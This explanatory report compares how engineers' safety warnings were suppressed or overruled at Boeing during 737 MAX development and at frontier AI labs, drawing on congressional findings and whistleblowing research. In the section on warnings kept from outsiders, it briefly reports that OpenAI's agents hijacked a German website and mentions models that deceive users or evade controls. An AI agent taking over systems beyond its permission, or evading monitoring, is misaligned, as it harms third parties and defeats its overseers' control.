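# Suppression of engineer dissent and whistleblowing at Boeing and at AI labs

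## The two industries and the ways a warning can be stopped

Boeing builds airliners. Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build some of the most capable AI models. Companies in both industries pay people to look for dangers in their own products. Some of those people say they found a danger, warned their managers, and were then pressured, ignored, told to keep quiet or fired. Their accounts raise the question of what keeps such warnings from reaching those who could act on them.

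Boeing is much better documented than the AI labs. Two crashes prompted an 18-month congressional investigation that collected an estimated 600,000 pages of documents. No comparable record exists so far for any AI lab, so outsiders depend on court filings, leaks and what staff choose to publish.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of a jet first certified in 1967. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), traced both of the MAX's fatal crashes in part to one piece of software. The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot by moving the horizontal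 stabilizer, a surface at the tail. MCAS used input from only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors on the fuselage, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

In March 2016 two senior managers on the MAX program approved a redesign that gave MCAS more authority over the stabilizer at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee found it unclear whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with its request to the FAA.

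On October 29, 2018, false sensor readings set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 after it left Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, after a faulty sensor again triggered MCAS. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had grounded it.

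Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so its conclusions warrant more caution than the documents they rest on. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. The committee responded that if a compliant airplane model could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself needed repair.

### Delegated certification

A US manufacturer cannot sell an airliner until the FAA has certified the design, but the agency does not do all the checking itself. The FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains that federal law lets the agency delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private persons. Companies do this work under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a program that dates from 2005. The federal rules in the eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* define the ODA holder as the company that obtains the authorization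 and the ODA unit as the group within it that performs the FAA's functions. At Boeing in the MAX years, members of the unit were called authorized representatives. They were Boeing employees, but they acted for the FAA when they checked whether a system met the agency's requirements.

There is a sensible case for delegation, since the people who know an aircraft best work for its maker, the FAA has limited staff, and aviation authorities in other countries delegate too. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep novel or safety-critical ones for itself. In 2013, it initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

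An authorized representative who finds a problem is supposed to report it to the FAA but depends on Boeing for salary and promotion. Interfering with the representative's judgment through schedule, cost or threats is called undue pressure. FAA enforcement cases settled in December 2015 had already exposed Boeing employees who represented the company when they were supposed to represent the agency. Boeing paid $12 million, and the settlement barred the people in the top two posts of its ODA program from advocating for Boeing. The House committee still documented four instances on the MAX program in which representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests. Not all of these broke a rule, because in multiple cases no rule required the representative to tell the FAA what he or she knew.

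Whether delegation itself is to blame remains contested. An expert review after the crashes judged the certification process effective, and the House committee's senior Republican, Sam Graves, said it "clearly dispels the narrative" of a broken system, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The committee's Democratic chairman, Peter DeFazio, said that 346 people had died because the system failed. The FAA responded to the House report that its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs," as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. US airlines had only one passenger fatality between 2010 and 2018, which supports delegation in general. It is weaker evidence that engineers' warnings are heard, because a concern can go unheard for years on an aircraft that never crashes.

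### Frontier AI labs

Safety researchers at a frontier lab test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for whether they deceive users or evade controls. They also build safeguards and monitoring. The lab uses their results in deciding whether to release a model, which can bring them into conflict with colleagues who have a launch date to meet. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described the model as much harder to monitor than earlier ones and said that OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned."

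Much of what these researchers know is confidential. Training methods are trade secrets, the models are worth stealing, and the detailed results of a test for bioweapons knowledge could be dangerous to publish. These are real reasons for secrecy, but the secrecy also means that an employee who wants to warn the public may be unable to prove the point without breaking a promise to the company. Boeing's designs are confidential too, but the FAA has to approve them.

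Much of the pay at AI labs is equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. It typically vests in installments over several years, and at a privately held lab, employees can turn it into cash only when the company permits a sale or lists its shares. A researcher may therefore hold most of their wealth in the company they are thinking of criticizing. If a public warning lowers the company's value, it also lowers the value of the researcher's stake, so the researcher has a reason to stay quiet even if no one makes a threat.

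As of early December 2026, no US law requires a government body to approve an AI model before release. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before launch, Cameron reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalized a testing framework in August but had not published it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later in September, the White House announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles reported in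 *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

The government's influence in practice may be larger than its legal powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. It also said that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The act is one of three proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model, none of which Congress has enacted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that emerging rules elsewhere, including bills in the US states, center on having companies adopt and publish safety frameworks. These frameworks set out how a lab will test for dangerous abilities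 and what it will do if it finds them.

A safety researcher at an AI lab has no equivalent of the FAA official whose signature the company needs, or of the airworthiness standards. An aviation engineer can at least argue that a design fails a written requirement, but an AI researcher often has to argue from a forecast that colleagues do not share.

### Warnings suppressed and warnings overruled

Dissent is disagreement with a decision, voiced inside the organization. Whistleblowing is reporting suspected danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside the organization or outside. An engineer who objects in a design meeting is dissenting, and becomes a whistleblower by taking the objection to an ethics office or the FAA. Retaliation is harm done to an employee's job or prospects because they raised a concern. Most disputes are over whether that was the employer's reason, since the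 employer can usually offer another. Retaliation can also have a chilling effect, in which other employees see what happened and stop speaking up. Some reports are protected disclosures, meaning the law forbids the employer to punish the employee for making them, though the extent of that protection differs between aviation and AI.

Suppression is any act or arrangement, intentional or not, that stops people from voicing a warning, passing it on or hearing it. A warning that managers fairly consider and reject is overruled, not suppressed. The MAX program includes an example of each.

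In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about whether pilots could cope with repeated MCAS activation and how faulty angle-of-attack data would affect the system. Both conditions were central to the crashes. The House committee found that Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not inform the FAA. This counts as suppression even if no one told the representative to keep quiet, because the arrangement allowed the FAA's own delegate to know of a danger without the FAA learning of it.

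The overruled warning came in 2013, when a Boeing engineer suggested fitting the MAX, like the 787, with synthetic airspeed, a computed speed used to check the measured one. Management rejected the idea because of its cost and because it could have jeopardized the program's directive to avoid simulator training for pilots. Management heard the request and had reasons for refusing it, however poor they may look now. But the line is not sharp, because managers who have already decided to refuse anything that adds training are unlikely to give a fair hearing to a proposal that does.

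### Five points at which a warning can stop

A warning has to get from the person who sees the danger to someone with the power to act, and sometimes outside the organization. It can stop at five points.

1. The employee never voices it. This can happen at a regulator as well as at a company. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 34 percent of those who responded gave fear of retribution as one reason why employees do not report safety issues.

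2. The employee voices it, but it does not get passed up. The representative of 2016 is the clearest case. For authorized representatives the FAA counts as "up," since they act on its behalf. Four of them also knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, where federal guidance assumes four. The House committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

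3. It reaches decision-makers, and they do not act on it. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts over a rudder cable on the MAX and over lightning protection on the 787. Overruled warnings end here too, so the bare fact of inaction does not settle whether anyone suppressed anything.

4. The organization punishes the person who raised it. The warning itself may already have arrived by then, and the damage falls on the next one. In October 2026 Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported that OpenAI had fired three employees, one of whom believed the reason was that they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The reason is in dispute.

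5. The organization keeps it from outsiders, such as regulators, customers or the public. Boeing went on delivering MAX aircraft after it knew that on most of them a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work, and it told neither the FAA nor the pilots. In AI the nearest example concerns an incident, not an employee's warning. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, and company officials knew for weeks before the public did, according to a Reuters report that Irwin quotes.

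The same warning can face several of these obstacles, and each needs a different remedy. A law against retaliation does little about a manager who forgets to forward a concern, and a duty to publish test results is little help if an employee was too frightened to write the concern down.

### The kinds of evidence

Internal messages are hard to explain away because people wrote them before they knew how things would turn out. But an investigator, a litigant, a leaker or the company selected which messages to release, and a bitter joke reads differently without the routine emails around it. Surveys reach staff who would never complain in public. Anonymity makes those staff candid, but it also prevents anyone from checking their answers or learning which incidents prompted them.

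People who file complaints often know the details better than any outsider, and those who testify under oath risk prosecution if they lie. They also have an interest in the outcome, whether money, reinstatement or vindication, as do the managers who contradict them. People choose whether to sign an open letter or resign, so the number who do is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff think. A contract is more reliable evidence because anyone with a copy can read exactly what it forbids, but it doesn't show how often the company enforced it. Experiments can isolate a cause, but their participants usually have no career at stake.

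The company controls most of the records of internal warnings. It decides what to keep and what to release unless a court, regulator or legislature compels it, and Congress asked Boeing for the MAX files only after two crashes. Investigators who already know the cause of a crash look for warnings that match it. Engineers at a large manufacturer raise many concerns, but hardly anyone publishes the minor or mistaken ones. Without those, it is hard to say how often a company ignores a warning that deserved attention, or how easily Boeing's managers could have distinguished the concerns of 2016 from the rest.

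## Experiments and large studies of employee silence and retaliation

Researchers have studied employee silence at many other employers, mostly in cases where no disaster had shown which warnings to look for. Their work gives some idea of how often people keep a concern to themselves, why they do it, and what happens to those who speak up. Little of it concerns safety engineers. The best-known figures come from students, corporate fraud cases and the records of a company that sells whistleblower hotlines, so they apply only partly to Boeing or an AI lab.

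Silence is also hard to study directly because researchers can hardly ever observe an insider who decides against reporting (Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr, 2016). They instead ask people what they have kept quiet about, stage wrongdoing in a laboratory and watch how participants respond, or study those who did speak up and try to draw conclusions about those who didn't.

### Why employees keep quiet

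In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman divided people's responses to a declining organization into exit (leaving) and voice (trying to change it from within). Loyalty inclines people toward voice. When leaving is easy, people have less reason to try to change the organization, so it can lose the people who noticed the problem. A researcher who resigns from an AI lab and publishes the reasons combines exit and voice. Many employees neither leave nor speak up. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) note in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* that later research on Hirschman's model found that dissatisfied employees often do not choose voice.

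In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) tried to explain why a whole workforce would keep quiet. Their theory, which they summarize in *Sounds of Silence*, starts with managers. Many managers feel threatened by criticism, especially from subordinates. Some also assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. So they stop asking for employees' views, keep decisions to themselves and react badly to unwelcome news. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The theory predicts more silence in companies that have many layers of management, compete on low cost or hired their top managers from outside.

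Parts of this have some support. *Antecedents and consequences of organisational silence* found that the attitudes of supervisors and top managers, along with opportunities to communicate, predicted how much employees kept back. This correlation would also appear if employees' silence led managers to stop asking. Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan later ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*, they found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. Employees who feel powerless may not be afraid of anything in particular.

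The sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed an explanation for employee silence that does not depend on fear. She studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damage to the seals in the booster rockets, because each safe return made the damage look normal. She called this the normalization of deviance. When it happens, people stop raising warnings because they no longer see a problem, so promising to protect them will not make them start again.

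Amy Edmondson defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that members can admit a mistake or ask an awkward question without being humiliated. Her theory predicts that a good team may report more errors than a bad one because it hides fewer.

For their 2003 study, Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. About a third had kept quiet about how the organization worked or performed. One said that colleagues who saw holes in the research process generally did not tell the project directors.

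Employees' reasons for staying silent were often social. The most common fear, which 30 percent mentioned, was being labeled a "troublemaker" or "complainer." 27.5 percent worried about damaging relationships, 25 percent thought speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5 percent feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. Some gave several reasons, and the fears overlap. Milliken and colleagues suggest that an employee with a bad label gets less information and help from colleagues, then does the job less well, and may eventually miss a promotion even if no manager intended to punish them.

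It is easy to read too much into the 85 percent figure, because the participants volunteered for a study of when people speak up, the interviewers asked them for examples of silence, and a single occasion was enough to count. The 22.5 percent who feared punishment were nine of the 40 participants.

### Experiments on refusing and reporting

Interviews depend on memory and candor, so some psychologists have staged wrongdoing instead. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and a colleague did this with Dutch students in 2012, and *On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) describes the procedure. An experimenter told each student about a planned sensory deprivation study with clear risks, said he meant to conceal the risks, and asked the student to write a message persuading fellow students to sign up. Students could report him to the university's ethics committee by ticking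 a box on a form and putting it in a mailbox.

Of the 149 students, 77 percent wrote the message, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported the experimenter. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, only 4 percent thought they would comply. Nearly 65 percent said they would report the experimenter, according to study notes from Storyboard That. Readers who feel sure they would have spoken up in a silent engineer's place are making the same kind of prediction.

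Bocchiaro and Zimbardo then adapted the procedure for 600 students in Palermo, 100 in each of six conditions. This time the experimenter said that earlier participants had suffered anxiety, depression and hallucinations after 24 hours of isolation, that he had forbidden some of them to leave, and that he now wanted to try 72 hours. He left the student alone for two minutes before asking for the message. The number who refused depended heavily on the condition.

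| What the student encountered | Refused, or predicted refusing |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 21% |
| A written description, with the question of what the student would do | 86% |
| Two other participants, both actors, refusing in the same room | 76% |
| News that an earlier student had refused | 26% |
| An added demand to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| An earlier improper request by a professor, which the student had turned down | 42% |

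The gap between prediction and behavior has appeared in two countries, but two of the same researchers worked on both studies. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo concede that the question "What would you do?" may have hinted that something was wrong. They measured only refusal in Palermo, so their results give no second estimate of how many people would report. Not every refusal was principled. One student thought the research was useful but refused because of the meetings.

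The results on personality also conflict. In the 2012 study, no personality measure separated the students who complied from the rest, while in Palermo those with less authoritarian attitudes refused more often. The larger sample in Palermo may alone explain the difference. The level of obedience varies much more between experiments. In *Defying unjust authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to an actor posing as another participant whenever he failed a trial. Only 30 percent obeyed to the end, possibly because the victim was one identifiable person and each new insult offered another chance to stop. In the recruiting experiments, the harm would come later and to strangers, which is closer to the position of an engineer who approves a faulty part.

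It is uncertain how far these findings apply to engineers. The students risked very little, since those in Palermo already had their €4 and no career depended on the form in the Dutch experiment. An engineer with a mortgage and unvested shares has much more to lose, which suggests less reporting. But an engineer also has professional duties, colleagues to consult, and months instead of minutes to decide, which suggests more. The experimenter also made his own bad faith explicit, whereas an engineer may have only an estimate of risk and a manager who sincerely disagrees with it. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) cites a standard definition of whistleblowing that concerns disclosure by members of an organization, and a student who visits a laboratory for 40 minutes is barely a member.

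### The chance that nobody reports

A low rate of reporting matters less when many people know of the danger, since one report may be enough. If each of *n* people independently reports with probability *p*, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If five engineers see the same fault and each reports at the Dutch students' rate (0.094 before rounding), the chance that nobody reports is 0.906⁵, or about 61 percent. If *p* is 0.3, it falls to about 17 percent.

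So a danger can go unreported even when several people know of it and nobody has ordered a cover-up. Four Boeing representatives knew about the test pilot's slow response to MCAS. If each had a 9.4 percent chance of reporting it, all four would stay silent about 67 percent of the time. The 9.4 percent rate comes from students, so the calculation shows only that silence from all four need not be surprising.

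But engineers who work together do not decide independently, partly because they share a manager. Suppose the average probability of reporting is still 0.3, but half of all teams have a manager who listens, and each engineer on those teams reports with probability 0.6. On the other teams, the manager has frightened everyone into silence. The chance that nobody reports is about 1 percent in the first group and 100 percent in the second, or about 51 percent overall, three times the figure for independent engineers. The good teams have more people willing to report than they need, but this does not help the bad teams. A company that looks only at its average could miss this problem.

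Engineers also watch how their colleagues act. In Palermo, the refusal rate rose from 21 to 76 percent when two other people in the room refused. Stanley Milgram found a similar effect in the 1960s, when an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks. About 65 percent obeyed on average, but only 10 percent did after watching others rebel, and more than 90 percent did after watching someone else obey. One open objection can therefore lead other people to object, but the first objector has no such example to follow.

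Colleagues can also discourage reporting. The British Psychological Society, summarizing a 2012 study by Marcia Miceli and colleagues, warned of a chilling effect when co-workers dismiss a concern. Their silence may have the same effect if each person takes it to mean that the matter is not serious. Of the 34 people in the 2003 interviews who had felt unable to speak up, 26 believed that colleagues knew of the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it.

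Suppose one of the five engineers reports a fault and the company visibly dismisses that person. If the dismissal cuts each of the four remaining engineers' probability of reporting from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance that the next fault goes unreported rises from 17 percent to about 66 percent. Losing the colleague would by itself have raised it only to 24 percent, and fear accounts for the rest of the increase. The fall to 0.1 is an assumption, since none of these experiments measured how punishing one person for refusing affected what the others did.

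Employees can come to believe that their company punishes dissent even if it doesn't. In an example from Morrison and Milliken, an employee dissents and soon afterward misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues conclude that the dissent caused the missed promotion, and the story spreads. Reassuring stories may have less effect. In Palermo, news that an absent student had refused, apparently without consequences, raised refusal by only five percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

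### What happens to people who report

The most cited figures on harm to whistleblowers come from research on corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and filtered out small companies and weak claims, leaving 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The cases settled without a verdict, so the frauds remain alleged. For each case, the researchers searched about 800 news articles to identify who first exposed the alleged fraud.

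Among frauds that a company's own management or board did not reveal, employees exposed 17 percent, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose job includes policing such fraud, exposed 7 percent. Employees had the advantage of coming across the evidence during their normal work.

The whistleblower stayed anonymous in 10 of the 27 employee cases. In 82 percent of the cases with a named whistleblower, that person reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their responsibilities significantly changed. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, was one of those named. He appeared on the cover of *Time* and probably received a settlement, but his co-workers shunned him, and he said, "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't."

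The well-known 82 percent figure is less reliable than it seems. It represents 14 of 17 cases, and one executive appears in more than one of them. Another of the 14 was a vice president who received a 27-month sentence, and a third was a newly hired chief executive who resigned after forcing the company to disclose its problems and was running another company within a year. Most people would not call either outcome retaliation. When an employee had sued for wrongful dismissal, Dyck and colleagues also could not tell whether the company had fired the employee for raising the matter internally or the employee had gone public in revenge for being fired.

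A much larger survey, the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, found a much lower figure. According to the CFA Institute's summary, 22 percent of US workers who had reported wrongdoing said they experienced retaliation. Both figures could be right, because the fraud study covers people who helped bring down a large company's share price, while the survey covers anyone who reported any misconduct. An engineer who publicly accuses Boeing or OpenAI is more like the people in the fraud study, and one who tells a supervisor about a loose bracket is more like those in the survey.

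The survey's results also differ from those of the other research. Of those who witnessed wrongdoing, 65 percent said they had reported it, against 9 percent in the Dutch experiment. Of those who did not report, 46 percent cited fear of retaliation, about twice the share in the 2003 interviews. The wording of the questions probably matters, as does people's tendency to remember themselves as braver than they were. Surveys of intentions are even weaker evidence. BriefGlance's *A Third of US Workers Fear Retaliation for Reporting Misconduct* describes one, commissioned by an employment law firm, in which a third of more than 1,000 US workers said they would not report misconduct for fear of the consequences. The Dutch results give reason to doubt that the other two-thirds would all report it.

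Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, and three such cases in the fraud study had paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. In healthcare, where companies do a lot of business with the government, employees exposed 7 of 17 frauds, or 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare also had a smaller share of lawsuits that the researchers classed as frivolous, so the rewards do not seem to have led to many false claims. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that new legal protection for employees in 2002 had any effect, though they had only five employee cases from afterward. It isn't obvious how to offer similar rewards for reporting safety problems, because averting a danger leaves no recovered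 money to share.

Outside auditors face a similar problem. Companies changed auditors in half of the 16 cases in which the auditor exposed the fraud, compared with about 15 percent of all frauds that outsiders exposed. Auditors who exposed fraud did not win significantly more business elsewhere. The outside safety auditors that AI developers are now supposed to hire would have the same reason for caution if developers can replace them at will.

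### Internal reports and later lawsuits

Most employee reports never leave the company. In *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, Stubben and Welch (2018) analyzed more than 1.2 million internal reports by employees of public US companies, using records from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems. They measured system use by how many reports employees filed, how detailed the reports were and how often managers looked at them. Companies with system use one standard deviation higher had 6.9 percent fewer lawsuits over the following three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements.

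Stubben and Welch take this to mean that all companies have problems, and companies that hear about them early can fix them. That fits Edmondson's prediction about good teams. But it does not prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because the companies with more reports were also older and more profitable, and good management could produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Earlier research had found that companies with more external whistleblowing later faced more lawsuits. Both results can be true, since employees may report externally when internal reporting has failed.

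*Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) used a larger set of more than 2 million reports from over 1,000 companies and again described more reports as a good sign. In this set, 71.5 percent of the people reporting gave their names. It also found that secondhand reports were more useful in avoiding lawsuits and fines, because firsthand reports more often concerned minor grievances, such as a broken thermostat. A manager who dismisses a warning as hearsay may therefore be ignoring the more useful kind of report. The data came from the same supplier, so this is not an independent replication.

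The supplier's own newer figures, in NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026), cover 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organizations with about 77 million employees, or roughly three reports per 100 employees. Whether that rate is high or low depends on how much there was to report, which the rate doesn't measure.

Stubben and Welch found less use of internal reporting systems at fast-growing companies and at companies where shareholders had little power over management. Both descriptions could apply to a frontier AI lab, although the study covered only publicly traded companies. Compliance officers also told Stubben and Welch that many executive teams had a stated goal of zero reports, which a company can reach by not telling employees about the hotline. To learn about unreported concerns, a company has to ask employees, as Boeing did in a 2016 survey of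 its authorized representatives.

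## Internal messages at Boeing and OpenAI

Unlike hotline counts, emails and chats between colleagues record the answers worried employees got. Congressional investigators collected several such answers from the years when Boeing was developing MCAS. Far less of this material is public for OpenAI, mainly a newspaper's account of one exchange and the company's own report on the incident that followed it.

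### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

Pilots who switch to a new version of an aircraft need training in how it differs from the old one. The FAA sorts this training into five levels, from A to E. At Level A pilots only read printed material, and at Level B they can take a computer course without simulator time. Boeing wanted no more than Level B for pilots moving to the MAX from its predecessor, the 737 NG, because airlines could then switch them over quickly and cheaply. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that keeping training to Level B was a "design objective".

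Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid simulator training. In a December 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for the MAX, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. In January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest used all its options. Mark Forkner, a senior Boeing technical pilot, warned Teal and other managers in February 2015 that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers because there were too few simulators.

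In July 2014 Boeing announced that 737 NG pilots would not need a simulator course, although the FAA was still questioning that assumption. The agency provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016 and estimated that pilots could finish the course in about two hours, while Boeing had expected up to 16. A month later Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping to develop the training.

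An engineer who thought pilots might struggle with MCAS was in effect arguing for more training, which conflicted with Boeing's goal of limiting pilot training. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system, because presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact." An authorized representative agreed. Management also rejected synthetic airspeed partly because of concerns about training, a decision the engineer Curtis Ewbank later raised in a complaint.

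### What engineers asked about MCAS

On November 1, 2012, an engineer in the MAX's stability and control group emailed two Boeing test pilots about simulator sessions involving MCAS. One pilot in those sessions had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic, while another, helped by a colleague, had reacted in about four seconds. The engineer asked whether pilots with training and knowledge of MCAS would react fast enough for Boeing to rate such a failure "hazardous," or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" because some of them would not.

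Under FAA guidance quoted by the House committee, the failure of a single component should never produce a catastrophic condition. A catastrophic rating would therefore have made it very hard to justify running MCAS from one sensor. The committee quotes no reply to the engineer, but Boeing kept the lower rating, which did not require a second sensor.

Boeing recorded the slow reaction, with the word "catastrophic," in six internal documents on MCAS between 2015 and 2018. In them, it justified the "hazardous" rating on the ground that trained pilots, working together, would recognize the failure. But Teal said he learned of the slow reaction only while preparing for his 2020 interview with the committee, four years after he approved the MCAS redesign. Boeing found no record that it had shared the documents with the FAA, and said it had no obligation to do so. The engineer who raised the question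 had also assumed that pilots would know about MCAS. Boeing later removed the system from their manual, so even a sound answer in 2012 would have been about pilots who knew more about MCAS than the ones who flew the aircraft.

The best-known message dates from December 17, 2015. An engineer who was also an authorized representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures" or whether the system did some checking. The engineer seems not to have known the answer. The House committee says the concern was dismissed but quotes no reply. A check between the two sensors would have resolved it, but Boeing delivered the MAX without one. Boeing had put a safer version of MCAS on the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, which used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation.

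In March 2016 the redesign raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. On June 13 a test pilot noticed the software working against his attempts to trim the aircraft, or adjust the stabilizer so that the aircraft would hold its attitude. The engineer who had asked about the sensor studied the flight data, found that the "ratchiness" of MCAS was making the aircraft oscillate, and recommended logging the matter as a "squawk," a problem that Boeing tracks until someone resolves it.

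Two days later, in the same email chain, an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately," but it did not shut down on either of the flights that crashed. On June 16, another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. The reply was that it probably wasn't, except that "the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, which is close to what happened to both crews.

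Boeing held a meeting on June 22 to settle the matter. According to the minutes, participants agreed to raise the angle at which MCAS would activate, which they called an "easy fix," and saw no violation of any requirement. They also discussed a false high reading and concluded that other systems would react to it too, that MCAS would have a comparatively small effect, and that they did not need to redesign anything or do more flight tests. Boeing later told the committee that the experts and pilots involved had judged that a crew could manage repeated activation with well-understood techniques. Indonesian investigators who tested repeated activation in a simulator after the Lion Air crash found that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations if the pilot did not counter the software.

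Boeing seems to have overruled this warning rather than suppressed it. The engineers got replies within days and a meeting within nine days of the test flight, and the reasons they heard were technical, though poor. One reply misstated how the software worked, and Boeing later acknowledged that before certification it had not used simulator tests to evaluate the combined failures that could set off MCAS. None of the replies the committee quotes mentions cost or training, so it is unclear how much the commercial goal influenced them. However, many authorized representatives reported undue pressure in a Boeing survey that year.

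The warning was suppressed in that the authorized representative did not pass it on to the FAA. Boeing says that it repeatedly told the FAA that MCAS could now operate at low speed, and that agency staff observed the redesigned system in test flights. An unfinished FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules. Even if all of that is right, it shows only that the FAA was told about the redesign, not that it was told one of its own representatives had doubts.

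Committee staff selected these exchanges after the crashes, and their significance looks more obvious in hindsight than it did at the time. The same engineers may have asked about dozens of other failures that never happened and received equally brisk answers that turned out to be correct.

### Mark Forkner and the regulators

Forkner became the 737's chief technical pilot in 2015. His team developed the MAX's pilot training and dealt with the FAA officials who would decide how much training pilots needed. In March 2016 he asked to have MCAS taken out of the manual, telling the FAA that the system was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated far outside normal flight. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the MAX program's general manager, had approved the redesign of MCAS a few hours earlier. Both told the House committee that Forkner's team should have heard about the redesign, but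 neither was certain that it had. The committee found no evidence either way and could not interview Forkner.

Forkner's later messages suggest that he had not heard. In a November 2016 chat with another technical pilot, he described MCAS as "running rampant" in the simulator at low speed and said he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." The other pilot answered that it wasn't a lie, since no one had told them. When the chat became public in October 2019, Forkner's lawyer said that he had been describing a simulator that did not work properly, and Boeing repeated the explanation. In another message from November 2016, sent to an FAA official, Forkner wrote of "jedi-mind tricking" regulators into accepting the training that the FAA had already accepted.

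Forkner kept defending the training decision after the FAA had certified the aircraft. In March 2017 he told colleagues that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require a simulator. When some foreign airlines asked about simulator training that spring, he argued against it and persuaded at least one, which Bloomberg later identified as Lion Air, to drop the idea. In December 2017 he wrote to a colleague that he saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$." These messages suggest that he was not weighing whether pilots needed the training. Boeing had also given his team an award for avoiding it.

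In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US Justice Department charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. A grand jury indicted Forkner, one of the two pilots, that October. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a federal jury in Texas deliberated for less than two hours before acquitting him of the four remaining counts, all for wire fraud.

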